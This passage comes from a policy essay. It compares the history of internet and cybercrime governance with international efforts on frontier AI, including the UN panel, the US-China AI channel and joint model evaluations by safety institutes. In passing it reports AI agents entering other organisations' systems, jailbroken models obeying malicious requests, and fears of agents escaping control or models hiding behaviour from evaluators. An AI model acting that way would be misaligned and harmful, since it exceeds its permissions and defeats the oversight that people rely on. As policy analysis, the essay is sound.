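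This was true of the contract, but ICANN is still a Californian corporation, so American courts and sanctions apply to it. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, called the transition "a sham" because it left ICANN under American jurisdiction. According to a summary on ICANN's website, Russia's communications ministry replied to an ICANN questionnaire in 2017 by proposing that states govern domain names by treaty, that ICANN divide its responsibilities among several jurisdictions, or that ICANN receive immunity under American law.

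China was more positive. Li Xiaodong, the head of China's internet registry, CNNIC, sat on the group that coordinated the transition plan, according to CNNIC. CircleID's *China Shows Positive Attitude Towards IANA Transition* (2016) reports that the deputy head of China's internet regulator publicly welcomed the transition. Some American supporters of the transition, however, argued that it must be a good idea because China disliked it.

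China had not accepted the multistakeholder model. In 2014, President Xi had called for internet governance to be "multilateral, democratic, and transparent". CircleID's *From ICANN57 Hyderabad to the 3rd WIC Wuzhen Summit* (2016) attributes the word "multilateral" to an official who copied it from the Tunis Agenda. A simpler explanation is that China preferred governments to be in charge but welcomed any reduction in American control.

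*ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (2022), a retrospective by people who helped prepare the transition, concludes that the reforms appear to be working as intended. They were judging their own work, but the reforms have also faced at least one hard test. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain, and ICANN refused. Russia had already prepared for the possibility of being cut off with a 2019 law that provides for running the Russian part of the internet separately in an emergency.

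### A forum that decides nothing

The Internet Governance Forum, a discussion forum that dates from the Tunis summit, began with a temporary mandate, which the UN General Assembly renewed in 2010 and 2015. The Assembly made the forum permanent in December 2025, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

People often credit the forum's survival to its lack of power, and this seems partly right. Governments had to agree to each renewal, and if the forum had been able to make rules, one side or the other would have had a reason to end it. Even a small change proved sensitive in the 2025 negotiations. Some governments wanted a separate segment for governments, partly to meet the Tunis summit's call for "enhanced cooperation", while others feared that this would make the forum less multistakeholder. The compromise was a "dialogue among Governments with the participation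 of all stakeholders".

Having no power isn't enough to keep a forum alive, though. The NETmundial Initiative, which ICANN, the World Economic Forum and Brazil's internet steering committee launched in 2014, could not bind anyone, and it closed within two years. The Internet Governance Forum couldn't either, which helps to explain why no government ended it. But it also had a UN mandate and gave civil-society groups and developing countries regular access to companies and officials, which probably helps to explain why people kept coming.

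The forum's future is not secure either. The General Assembly has asked the secretary-general to propose sustainable funding but has not provided it. In *From Commitments to Practice*, a list of the Internet Society's priorities, Gahnberg warns that the governmental dialogue could lead to a two-tier forum.

It is also hard to tell what the forum achieves. The Internet Society says its joint report with ICANN credits the forum with progress in the internet's resilience and reach through "coordination—rather than control". Both organisations have an interest in the multistakeholder model, and it is difficult to trace network improvements to discussions at the forum. Governments that want binding rules have to go elsewhere, as Russia did.

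### Europe's cybercrime club

A criminal in one country can rob a hospital in another through servers in a third, so police need to get evidence from abroad before someone deletes it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001 to help them do this. Its parties must outlaw offences such as illegal access to computers, give their police powers to preserve and seize data, and assist one another's investigations.

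The convention is a club agreement, since countries outside the Council of Europe can join only by invitation. The Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, and 13 more states that had been invited to join. The parties include the United States and Japan, but also Brazil and Ghana, which both signed the 2012 treaty in Dubai.

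Russia helped negotiate the convention but was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* recounts. It objected to Article 32, which lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government if someone with the right to disclose the data consents. Alexander Seger, who used to run the convention's secretariat, doubts this explanation. He points out in Just Security that ministers had agreed to the provision in Moscow in 1999, and thinks Russia stayed out because it wanted control over information.

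China and India also stayed out of the Budapest Convention. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) reports that many people in the global South regarded the convention as European and unrepresentative. Russia used this complaint to build support for a UN treaty. The complaint was reasonable whatever Russia's motives, because the convention's members were asking most of the world to accept rules that others had written.

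### Russia gets a treaty, but not its text

Russia circulated a draft cybercrime treaty in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations over American and European opposition, according to *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank. As in Dubai, a majority had put a subject on the UN's agenda against the wishes of the United States and its allies, who decided to take part and try to change the text.

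The Russian draft contained vague bans on creating data "to mislead the user" and on inciting "extremist" activities. In *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*, Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026) describe the final convention as completely different. It mostly covers hacking and other offences that require a computer, along with online fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Seger found that negotiators had copied its main provisions on offences, police powers and cooperation from the Budapest Convention and rejected most of Russia's proposals.

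Russia did get some of what it wanted. The treaty's title mentions "information and communications technology systems", a broader term that Russia preferred to "cybercrime". Governments also agreed to negotiate an additional protocol that could cover more crimes. Canada and New Zealand failed to limit cooperation to the crimes listed in the treaty, so states can use the treaty to share electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one that carries a prison sentence of at least four years.

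In August 2024 Iran made a last attempt to remove several human rights safeguards and parts of the articles on child abuse material from the UN cybercrime convention. One of its targets was a clause against interpreting the convention as "permitting suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms". The negotiating committee voted 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions, to keep the clause. Russia and India were among the 23, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty*.

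After Iran lost all its votes, the chair asked the committee to adopt the convention by consensus, and nobody objected (Walker and Oliveira, *The Final Call*, 2024). The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024.

### What had changed since 2012?

One difference was that the committee needed a two-thirds majority for decisions on substance if consensus failed, as the chair explained in a session that Digital Watch summarised. A simple majority had been enough in Dubai. But a two-thirds rule would not have stopped the access clause there, which passed by 77 votes to 33 (70 per cent).

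The change in coalitions mattered more. In Dubai most developing countries voted against the Europeans on the access clause. In 2024 the European side won 102 votes, more than there are Western governments, so many of those developing countries must have voted with it. The losing side also reacted differently. Iran and Russia failed to remove the safeguards, but both later signed the convention.

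A deeper difference was that in 2012 governments disagreed about whether they should make international rules for the internet at all. But no one thinks that companies and engineers should write criminal law or decide when one country's police help another's. The multistakeholder model therefore gave Western governments less reason to reject a cybercrime treaty, though they still wanted outsiders to scrutinise it.

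The treaty also offered their police a possible legal route to evidence in countries outside the Budapest Convention, which Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that European governments valued. The Dubai text offered them hardly any benefit. The treaty was also less risky, because most of its text was familiar and a state may refuse a request that it believes is discriminatory. That right works much like an opt-out footnote in the Radio Regulations, since it lets a government accept the treaty without accepting every use of it.

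Pavlova and colleagues attribute the sudden agreement more to fatigue than to real convergence, after more than two years of talks had taken officials away from investigations. Fatigue may explain why the talks ended when they did, but it poorly explains why Germany signed in June 2026, nearly two years later, when it could have stayed out.

Russia won a vote to start negotiations on the convention, but consensus came only after the other governments had replaced most of Russia's text. Calling the convention a victory for the sovereignty model would therefore be misleading.

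### Ninety-six signatures and three ratifications

The UN Cybercrime Convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and gained 72 signatories at the ceremony. By 4 December 2026 it had 96, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two thirds of the EU's members (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had also signed. India, the Netherlands and Norway, which had all refused the Dubai treaty, signed in September 2026.

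Signing the convention is much easier than ratifying it. It takes effect only after 40 ratifications and so far has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all with reservations or declarations. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Qatar does not consider itself bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and intimate images, because it regards those articles as contrary to sharia and its social values. Meduza reports that Russia also plans to ratify with reservations.

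The United States joined the consensus in 2024 under President Biden but has not signed the treaty. It took no active part in the committee's January 2026 meeting, and Pavlova and colleagues think it is unlikely ever to join. Its absence is especially important because most of the data that foreign police want is stored in the country. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo quote an estimate that the treaty's practical value without the United States would be "close to zero". That may be too pessimistic, because other parties could still help one another, but those hoping for access to American data would gain little.

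Human rights groups oppose the convention because, as the American digital-rights group EFF argues, most of its police powers are mandatory, while each state decides how to apply the safeguards. If a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, an insult is a serious crime under the convention, and the country's police can ask another state for the critic's private messages. The other state may refuse if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish the critic's political opinions, but it does not have to. It can also order the company that hands over intercepted messages to keep the handover secret.

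The United States and about 40 or more other members of the Freedom Online Coalition shared some of these worries. The coalition warned that governments could misuse the treaty for repression at home and abroad, according to CEPA's *UN Threatens Internet Freedom, Privacy, and Due Process*. In *Human rights must be protected*, British diplomat Liz Page told the UN that Britain and others had insisted on safeguards because of such risks.

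Propp and Kennedy-Mayo point out that the safeguards go further than those in earlier UN crime treaties. The safeguards should help when a request reaches a government that wants to protect a critic, but they will do little when two repressive governments cooperate. Those governments could have helped each other without the convention, though.

Some of the old dispute returned as soon as governments discussed how to run the treaty. In January 2026 they failed to agree on rules for the treaty's decision-making conference. The EU, Japan and some Latin American states wanted broad access for companies and civil society, while Russia and the African Group wanted strict vetting. Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, reported that the African Group formally rejected the chair's last compromise.

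Governments are also due to consider the protocol at the next session, in January 2027. China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI, and Russia has submitted a long list of proposed crimes that includes extremism and the criminal use of AI. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the EU and Britain want evidence of gaps in existing law before anyone adds new crimes. The 2024 consensus had left these questions for later.

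### What each institution gave up

Russia's campaign also helped the Budapest Convention grow, which Russia probably did not want. Fourteen states, half of them African, joined between December 2023 and May 2026. Pavlova and colleagues think joining became easier once it no longer looked like a vote against a UN treaty. Like the clubs in Drezner's theory, the convention's members kept their rules and accepted that some major powers would stay outside, while institutions that kept both camps had to give up something other than broad membership.

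| Institution | Who takes part in decisions | What is binding | Did both camps stay? | What it traded away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRs (2012) | Governments, by majority if consensus fails | The new treaty for states that joined it, the 1988 one for the rest | No: 89 signed and 55 did not | Russia's internet chapter and most payment clauses, which was not enough |
| Radio Regulations | Governments, after technical studies that include companies | A treaty with exceptions for named countries | Yes | Uniform rules in every band |
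| IETF, address registries and ICANN | Engineers, companies, users and governments | Contracts for names and addresses; standards are voluntary | Yes, though Russia wanted control by treaty | American oversight of the root, and any power to impose standards |
| Internet Governance Forum | Anyone may take part, but it makes no binding decisions | Nothing | Yes | The power to decide |
| Budapest Convention | Member governments, with outsiders joining by invitation | A treaty | No: Russia, China and India are outside | Universal membership, in order to keep its rules |
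| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Governments, by two-thirds majority if consensus fails | A treaty, once 40 states have ratified it | Both signed, but the United States did not | Most of Russia's proposed crimes, the narrow scope that Canada wanted, and an early decision on further crimes |

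## Are governments dividing over frontier AI in the same way?

Governments are dividing in only partly the same way. They are again arguing about whether the UN should make rules for a powerful technology, and the United States is again opposed. But in 2012 every EU member refused the Dubai treaty, as the United States did, while by 2026 the Europeans were supporting UN work on AI that the United States had voted against. The United States was also discussing the dangers of AI directly with China.

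### Paris, New York and New Delhi

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments, including China and India, endorsed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Like some of the 55 states that did not sign in Dubai, the two governments refused the same text for different reasons.

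A year later the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Paraguay had signed the 2012 treaty, and no EU government voted with the United States this time.

The panel assesses evidence and cannot make rules. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies in their first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Milton Mueller's charge of "ITU-phobia" fits this vote better than it fitted Dubai, where governments were negotiating a treaty. But the United States may have been thinking about later negotiations, since climate negotiators have relied heavily on the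 reports of a similar UN panel.

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the next AI summit, held in New Delhi in the same month as the panel vote. But the declaration is voluntary, and Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether. The shared endorsement is therefore weak evidence of agreement. It shows that both governments will endorse an AI text that imposes no obligations, just as both camps endorsed the nonbinding Tunis Agenda in 2005.

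### What the United States objects to

That September, the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. President Trump had just called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, an opinion piece for the news site Semafor, Gold (2026) thought this put Trump at odds even with China's President Xi.

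Trump repeated the objection on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used reports from the White House press pool, has "robust regulation" instead. The difference matters because a government that opposes only "globalist" rules could still pass strict ones at home. In both versions Trump also rejected anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, so he was probably objecting to more than UN regulation. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management.

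In 2012 American delegates argued that companies, engineers and civil society should share in decisions about the internet. Trump's main argument about AI is that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

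The administration does organise other governments when this serves its aims. It leads Pax Silica, a group that tries to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs the AI industry needs. The group's non-binding declaration has 24 signatories. At its June 2026 summit, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring the growth of AI. So the United States accepts international coordination on AI, but resists common rules that would limit its own companies.

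### China's two channels

China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. In September 2026, a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether direct talks with the United States meant China had changed its mind. The spokesperson repeated China's position and said it was willing to pursue both direct talks and work through the UN, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

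China still appeals to sovereignty, but the right it emphasises has changed. Russia's draft in Dubai would have given each state the right to regulate the internet inside its borders. In a July 2026 speech, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, described digital sovereignty as each country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This should appeal to governments that want to buy from both China and its main rival in AI. It also suits China as a seller, because that rival is pressing customers to avoid Chinese products.

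China is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an alternative institutional structure. China can do this without giving up on the UN, where it often has a majority on its side but cannot choose the staff or the agenda. It would have more say over both in an organisation based in Shanghai.

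Twenty-nine governments is a modest start compared with the 89 that signed in Dubai. Well over a hundred of the UN's 193 members have joined neither the Chinese organisation nor Pax Silica.

### Europe and the developing countries in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All member states had a seat, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 companies, civil-society groups and other organisations also took part. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

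The EU supported both the UN's role and the multistakeholder model. In the EU statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola welcomed the first UN meeting of all members devoted to AI governance and called the involvement of non-governmental groups "an essential precondition" for its relevance. He asked governments to protect the scientific panel from outside pressure and warned against a race to the bottom. In Dubai, the Europeans had resisted bringing the internet into a UN agency where only governments vote. The Dialogue is easier for them to accept because it is open to non-governmental groups and does not vote on treaties.

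The EU has only partly changed sides. It joined Pax Silica in June, and in the summer it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Viola also spoke of a "sovereign AI ecosystem" for Europe, with its own computing power. European governments want common evidence and some common rules, but they also worry about falling behind.

Developing countries mostly wanted capacity-building from Geneva, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and the ability to regulate AI. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received beforehand, governments were the only group to put this first, while most other groups put safety first. The published ranking does not separate rich governments from poor ones, but most UN members are developing countries, and they have the most to gain from such help. A proposal that offers only safety rules will therefore have little to attract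 many of the governments whose votes it needs.

The scientific panel gave them some support, arguing that countries are divided by unequal power to influence how AI develops as well as by unequal access to it. South Africa's delegate had similarly complained in Dubai that internet bodies treated people in developing countries as mere consumers.

At a Brookings discussion two weeks later, several participants thought the Geneva meeting had given these governments their first real opportunity to shape AI governance, while others found the meeting too abstract. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is authorized to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

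### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held a first discussion of AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington late that month, they agreed to continue it as a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

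The United States and China published separate accounts of their planned AI talks, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November", while China announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text did not use the new term.

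Delegates in Dubai spent days arguing over the word "security" because they all had to accept the same text. Two governments that issue separate announcements can avoid such a fight, but the separate wording may also hide a real disagreement. The American term, "superintelligence", usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. If China read it that way, it could conclude that the channel did not cover an accident with an ordinary model. The Americans probably do not intend this, since Trump uses the term for AI in general.

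Governments had added little detail by mid-November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert.

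Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not start a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention an agreement on military decisions or a session of the new dialogue. At the start of December it was still unclear whether the promised November exchange had taken place. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

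So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have published nothing that would let outsiders check whether they do. This still goes further than a declaration like New Delhi's, because a working channel requires both governments to appoint people and decide what to tell them.

### What has carried over from 2012

The United States fears UN control as much as it did in Dubai, and more of that fear now concerns bodies that can't make binding rules. In 2012 the fear had a plausible basis in Resolution 3, which invited governments to keep raising the internet at ITU meetings. Governments are doing something similar with AI through the Dialogue and the panel's annual reports. The United States can argue that regular discussion will create pressure for rules, even if no single meeting adopts any.

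Resentment of unequal access has also returned, and the gap is wider now. In 2012 most countries had their own internet companies and networks, however small, whereas hardly any can train a frontier model today. The African states demanded a right of access to international telecommunications partly because sanctions could cut a country off. Governments that need American chips or Chinese models can have the same worry about AI, which Jia's definition of sovereignty directly addresses.

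Both large powers are also courting undecided countries. At its June 2026 summit, the G7 group of rich democracies included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in its discussions. India and Kenya had not signed the 2012 Dubai treaty, but South Korea, Brazil and Egypt had. The EU and nine countries joined Pax Silica as new partners that month. Of the nine, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had stayed out of the 2012 treaty, while Argentina, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, had signed it.

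Whether a government signed in Dubai therefore does not reliably predict its position on AI. Shifting alliances may help AI negotiators, as they did at the radio conferences. Germany can oppose the United States by supporting the UN panel and still join an American group on supply chains in the same year.

### Which differences help and which hurt

Frontier AI is far more concentrated than telecommunications was. The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If the two agreed, Drezner's theory predicts that other countries would mostly follow.

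The same concentration gives each of the two powers a veto in practice. The signatories in Dubai could apply their treaty among themselves, but rules for frontier models would not cover many of the developers if either power stayed out. Countries that had no say in a bargain between the two might also resent it, as many resented the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

The shift in American policy from principle to national advantage could make limited agreements easier to reach. A government that objects in principle to any majority of states governing a technology has little to trade, but one that mainly wants to stay ahead could accept rules that preserve its lead or slow its rival as much as itself. Bessent, for example, is willing to exchange testing methods with China, though he rejects common regulation.

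Only one country can lead in frontier AI. If the United States believes that a safety rule will delay it by six months, it may refuse the rule even if it would make both the United States and China safer. China may suspect that a proposal to slow down is meant to keep it in second place. Neither problem was important in Dubai, because a carrier in Kenya did not lose if one in Sweden gained. On balance, this difference makes limits on frontier AI harder to agree on than telecommunications rules, though it need not prevent exchanges that leave the lead unchanged.

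It has also separated the United States from some of its old partners. The Europeans and many civil-society groups supported the American position in 2012 because they shared the multistakeholder principle, but they have less reason to defend an American advantage. This makes a repeat of the 89–55 split less likely, but it could leave the United States outside an agreement that nearly everyone else accepts.

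AI companies can go on training and selling models under national law if international talks fail, so the lack of an older treaty to fall back on raises the stakes less than it might seem to. The lack of a treaty also makes a new one harder to write, because negotiators have no text to amend and no agreed definitions, and they must first settle who will take part.

Failure to coordinate could be more harmful for AI, because the worst dangers exceed anything a bad telecommunications treaty could have produced. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting. The shared worries include attacks on infrastructure, help for someone building a biological weapon, and AI agents that escape control. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered other organisations'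 systems, including an Australian government site.

In the earlier bargaining example, the two blocs split because each got 2.5 without an agreement, while a common rule gave them only 4 in total. Suppose both also think a common rule would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and that each would lose 20 in that catastrophe. Each then expects to lose 1 point by going without a rule, so its no-agreement payoff falls to 1.5 and a deal with a transfer becomes possible.

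Now suppose one bloc thinks the reduction would be only 1 percentage point. Without an agreement, it expects a payoff of 2.3, while the worried bloc expects 1.5. A deal is still possible, because these add up to 3.8, less than the 4 they would share under an agreement. But the less worried bloc will accept no less than 2.3, which leaves the other with at most 1.7. Being less afraid is a bargaining advantage, so a government may play down a danger it takes seriously in private. If both do this, they may fail to reach an agreement that both want.

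A shared danger is the difference from the Dubai dispute most likely to make agreement easier, provided that governments believe the danger is real and think a common rule would reduce it. Trump's speeches suggest that he accepts the danger more readily than the idea that a common rule would reduce it.

Rapid AI progress mostly makes agreement harder. According to the UN panel, the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that trend continued, their capacity would grow roughly three- to sixfold in the ten months between the Dialogue's two sessions. A detailed treaty could be out of date before it took effect, as opponents of AI clauses in the ITRs argued. Governments can respond by agreeing on simple duties, such as warning one another, and leaving technical details to a group that meets often. Rapid progress may also produce a frightening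 accident that persuades reluctant governments to agree, though nobody can plan on one.

Companies have also taken a more central role. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to a working lunch with the G7 leaders in June. Their knowledge of the models could make rules more practical. But such a meeting is a narrow version of the multistakeholder model, since it leaves out most of the engineers and civil-society groups that defended that model in 2012.

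### Dubai or the nuclear hotline?

Dubai may be the wrong precedent, because it differs from the AI talks in so many ways. *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong's study of how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam, found that officials often chose historical parallels for their surface resemblance and kept using them after others had pointed out the differences. Dubai and the AI talks are similar on the surface, since both involve the UN, sovereignty and an American refusal.

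Other people have drawn comparisons with the Cold War instead. ChinaTechNews likened the new incident channel to a nuclear hotline. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, also cited the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. This comparison gives more reason for hope than Dubai does, because two hostile governments built those contacts when both feared an accidental war. But LaRoche cautioned that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

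The two precedents suit different negotiations. The UN Dialogue resembles Dubai because it includes nearly every government, and most of them do not build frontier AI and want a larger say. The channel between Washington and Beijing is closer to a hotline. Its success depends on whether the two rivals fear the same accident, and a dispute in Geneva about the UN's role need not affect it. Neither precedent helps much with chip exports, where one government is deliberately holding the other back.

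### One organisation or several?

Some people would prefer a single international body for AI to this collection of panels, clubs and private talks. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, assessed the idea using the history of other international bodies. A central organisation could carry more political weight and save governments from duplicating work. But it could also be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership.

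They found it harder to judge "forum shopping", in which a government takes its proposal to whichever body is likely to favour it. A central organisation could discourage this, but moving to a new forum can also help if the old one is stuck. They concluded that the effect of centralising depends on how the central body is designed, and that a bad one could be worse than none. They also thought fragmentation would probably continue for some time, and it has continued in the six years since.

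The telecommunications record supports their caution. The 2012 ITRs covered so many subjects that governments rejected the whole text over two or three provisions, while they continued to agree on the narrower Radio Regulations. Forum shopping has had mixed results. Russia got a UN cybercrime treaty but not the text it wanted, and Huawei got nothing from the ITU for its new internet protocol.

Fragmentation is hard on small countries, though. In July 2026 alone, governments could attend the UN Dialogue, an ITU summit on AI and a forum on the information society in Geneva, followed by the launch of China's organisation in Shanghai. A large foreign ministry can send specialists to all of them, but a small one may have a single official who covers both AI and telecommunications, and other governments may settle a question at a meeting that official misses.

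A body like the UN Dialogue could reduce this problem by keeping every government informed while smaller groups negotiated separately on evaluations, incidents and chips. A quarrel about chips would then be less likely to stop governments from warning each other about a dangerous model. But separating the three subjects would weaken developing countries' bargaining power, because they could no longer demand help with computing power in return for supporting safety rules.

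## Can rival governments share evaluations of frontier models?

Governments already test some of their rivals' AI models and publish methods that anyone can copy. They rarely exchange anything that would reveal a secret or commit them to act.

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model could break into the computers that run a power grid. It could share four things with an institute abroad:

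- its test method, such as a set of 40 hacking tasks with instructions for running and scoring them
- its result, for example that the model completed 12 of the tasks
- access to the model, so that the other institute can run tests of its own
- a threshold that triggers action, such as a rule that developers must delay any model that completes more than 20 tasks

A government gives up little by sharing a test method, and the other institute can use it without trusting anyone. Results are harder to share because they show a rival how strong the model is, and the rival has to believe the tester. Access to the model would settle doubts about the results, but it could also expose trade secrets or give a hostile state a hacking tool. A common threshold is the hardest to agree on, since it could make a developer give up its lead. A government that accepts one will also want to know how the other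 side tests its models, what it finds and whether it is telling the truth, so a common threshold depends on sharing methods, results and access.

### Ten institutes and three joint tests

Government AI institutes from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China, India and Russia do not belong to it. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, since it had already removed "safety"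 from its own institute's name.

The first joint test took place in October and November 2024. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, American, British and Singaporean teams ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on three public benchmarks. These covered school mathematics, questions about short texts, and general knowledge in several languages, but no dangerous capabilities. The teams met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, so they could discuss how these choices affected the scores.

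Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The testers found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and that AI systems were not always reliable at grading the answers. A third exercise tested agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools) for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking (same department, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The testers were more interested in how to run such tests than in the models' results.

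The United States belongs to the network but did not take part in the second or third exercise, so membership is a poor guide to how much a government shares.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide covers automated tests of what a model can do, in which software grades the answers. It leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, of how a model tends to behave, and of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. Those tests matter most for anyone worried about a terrorist using a chatbot or an agent escaping control. So far the network's members have agreed on the least sensitive part of the subject. They plan to work on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026),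 an account by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### When a government tests its rival's models

In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

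A low score on a hacking test means that a model is less dangerous, which may reassure security officials, but customers may conclude that the model is simply worse. Governments can therefore use test results to promote their own country's models over a rival's. In September 2025 the American institute reported that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

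Some Americans want such tests to become routine. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. A Chinese magazine translated the proposal with an introduction that called the alleged threats a way to lobby for suppressing China (虎嗅网, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全*, 2026). The introduction was not an official reply, but a Chinese company could reasonably share that suspicion when its main competitor's government grades its products.

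A tester can also be unfair without falsifying anything. According to the network's guide, a prompt that works well on one model may work poorly on another, so evaluators have to experiment before they know what a model can do. A team that spent weeks on this with American models and 72 hours with a Chinese one would probably exaggerate the gap between them. Because Britain took part in the Kimi K3 test, the test is harder to dismiss as American marketing, but a Chinese reader still has to trust the testers.

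American politicians have the opposite worry, that foreign models will pass tests they should fail. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, a good result from a Chinese institute would not reassure American officials, and an American test might not be conclusive either.

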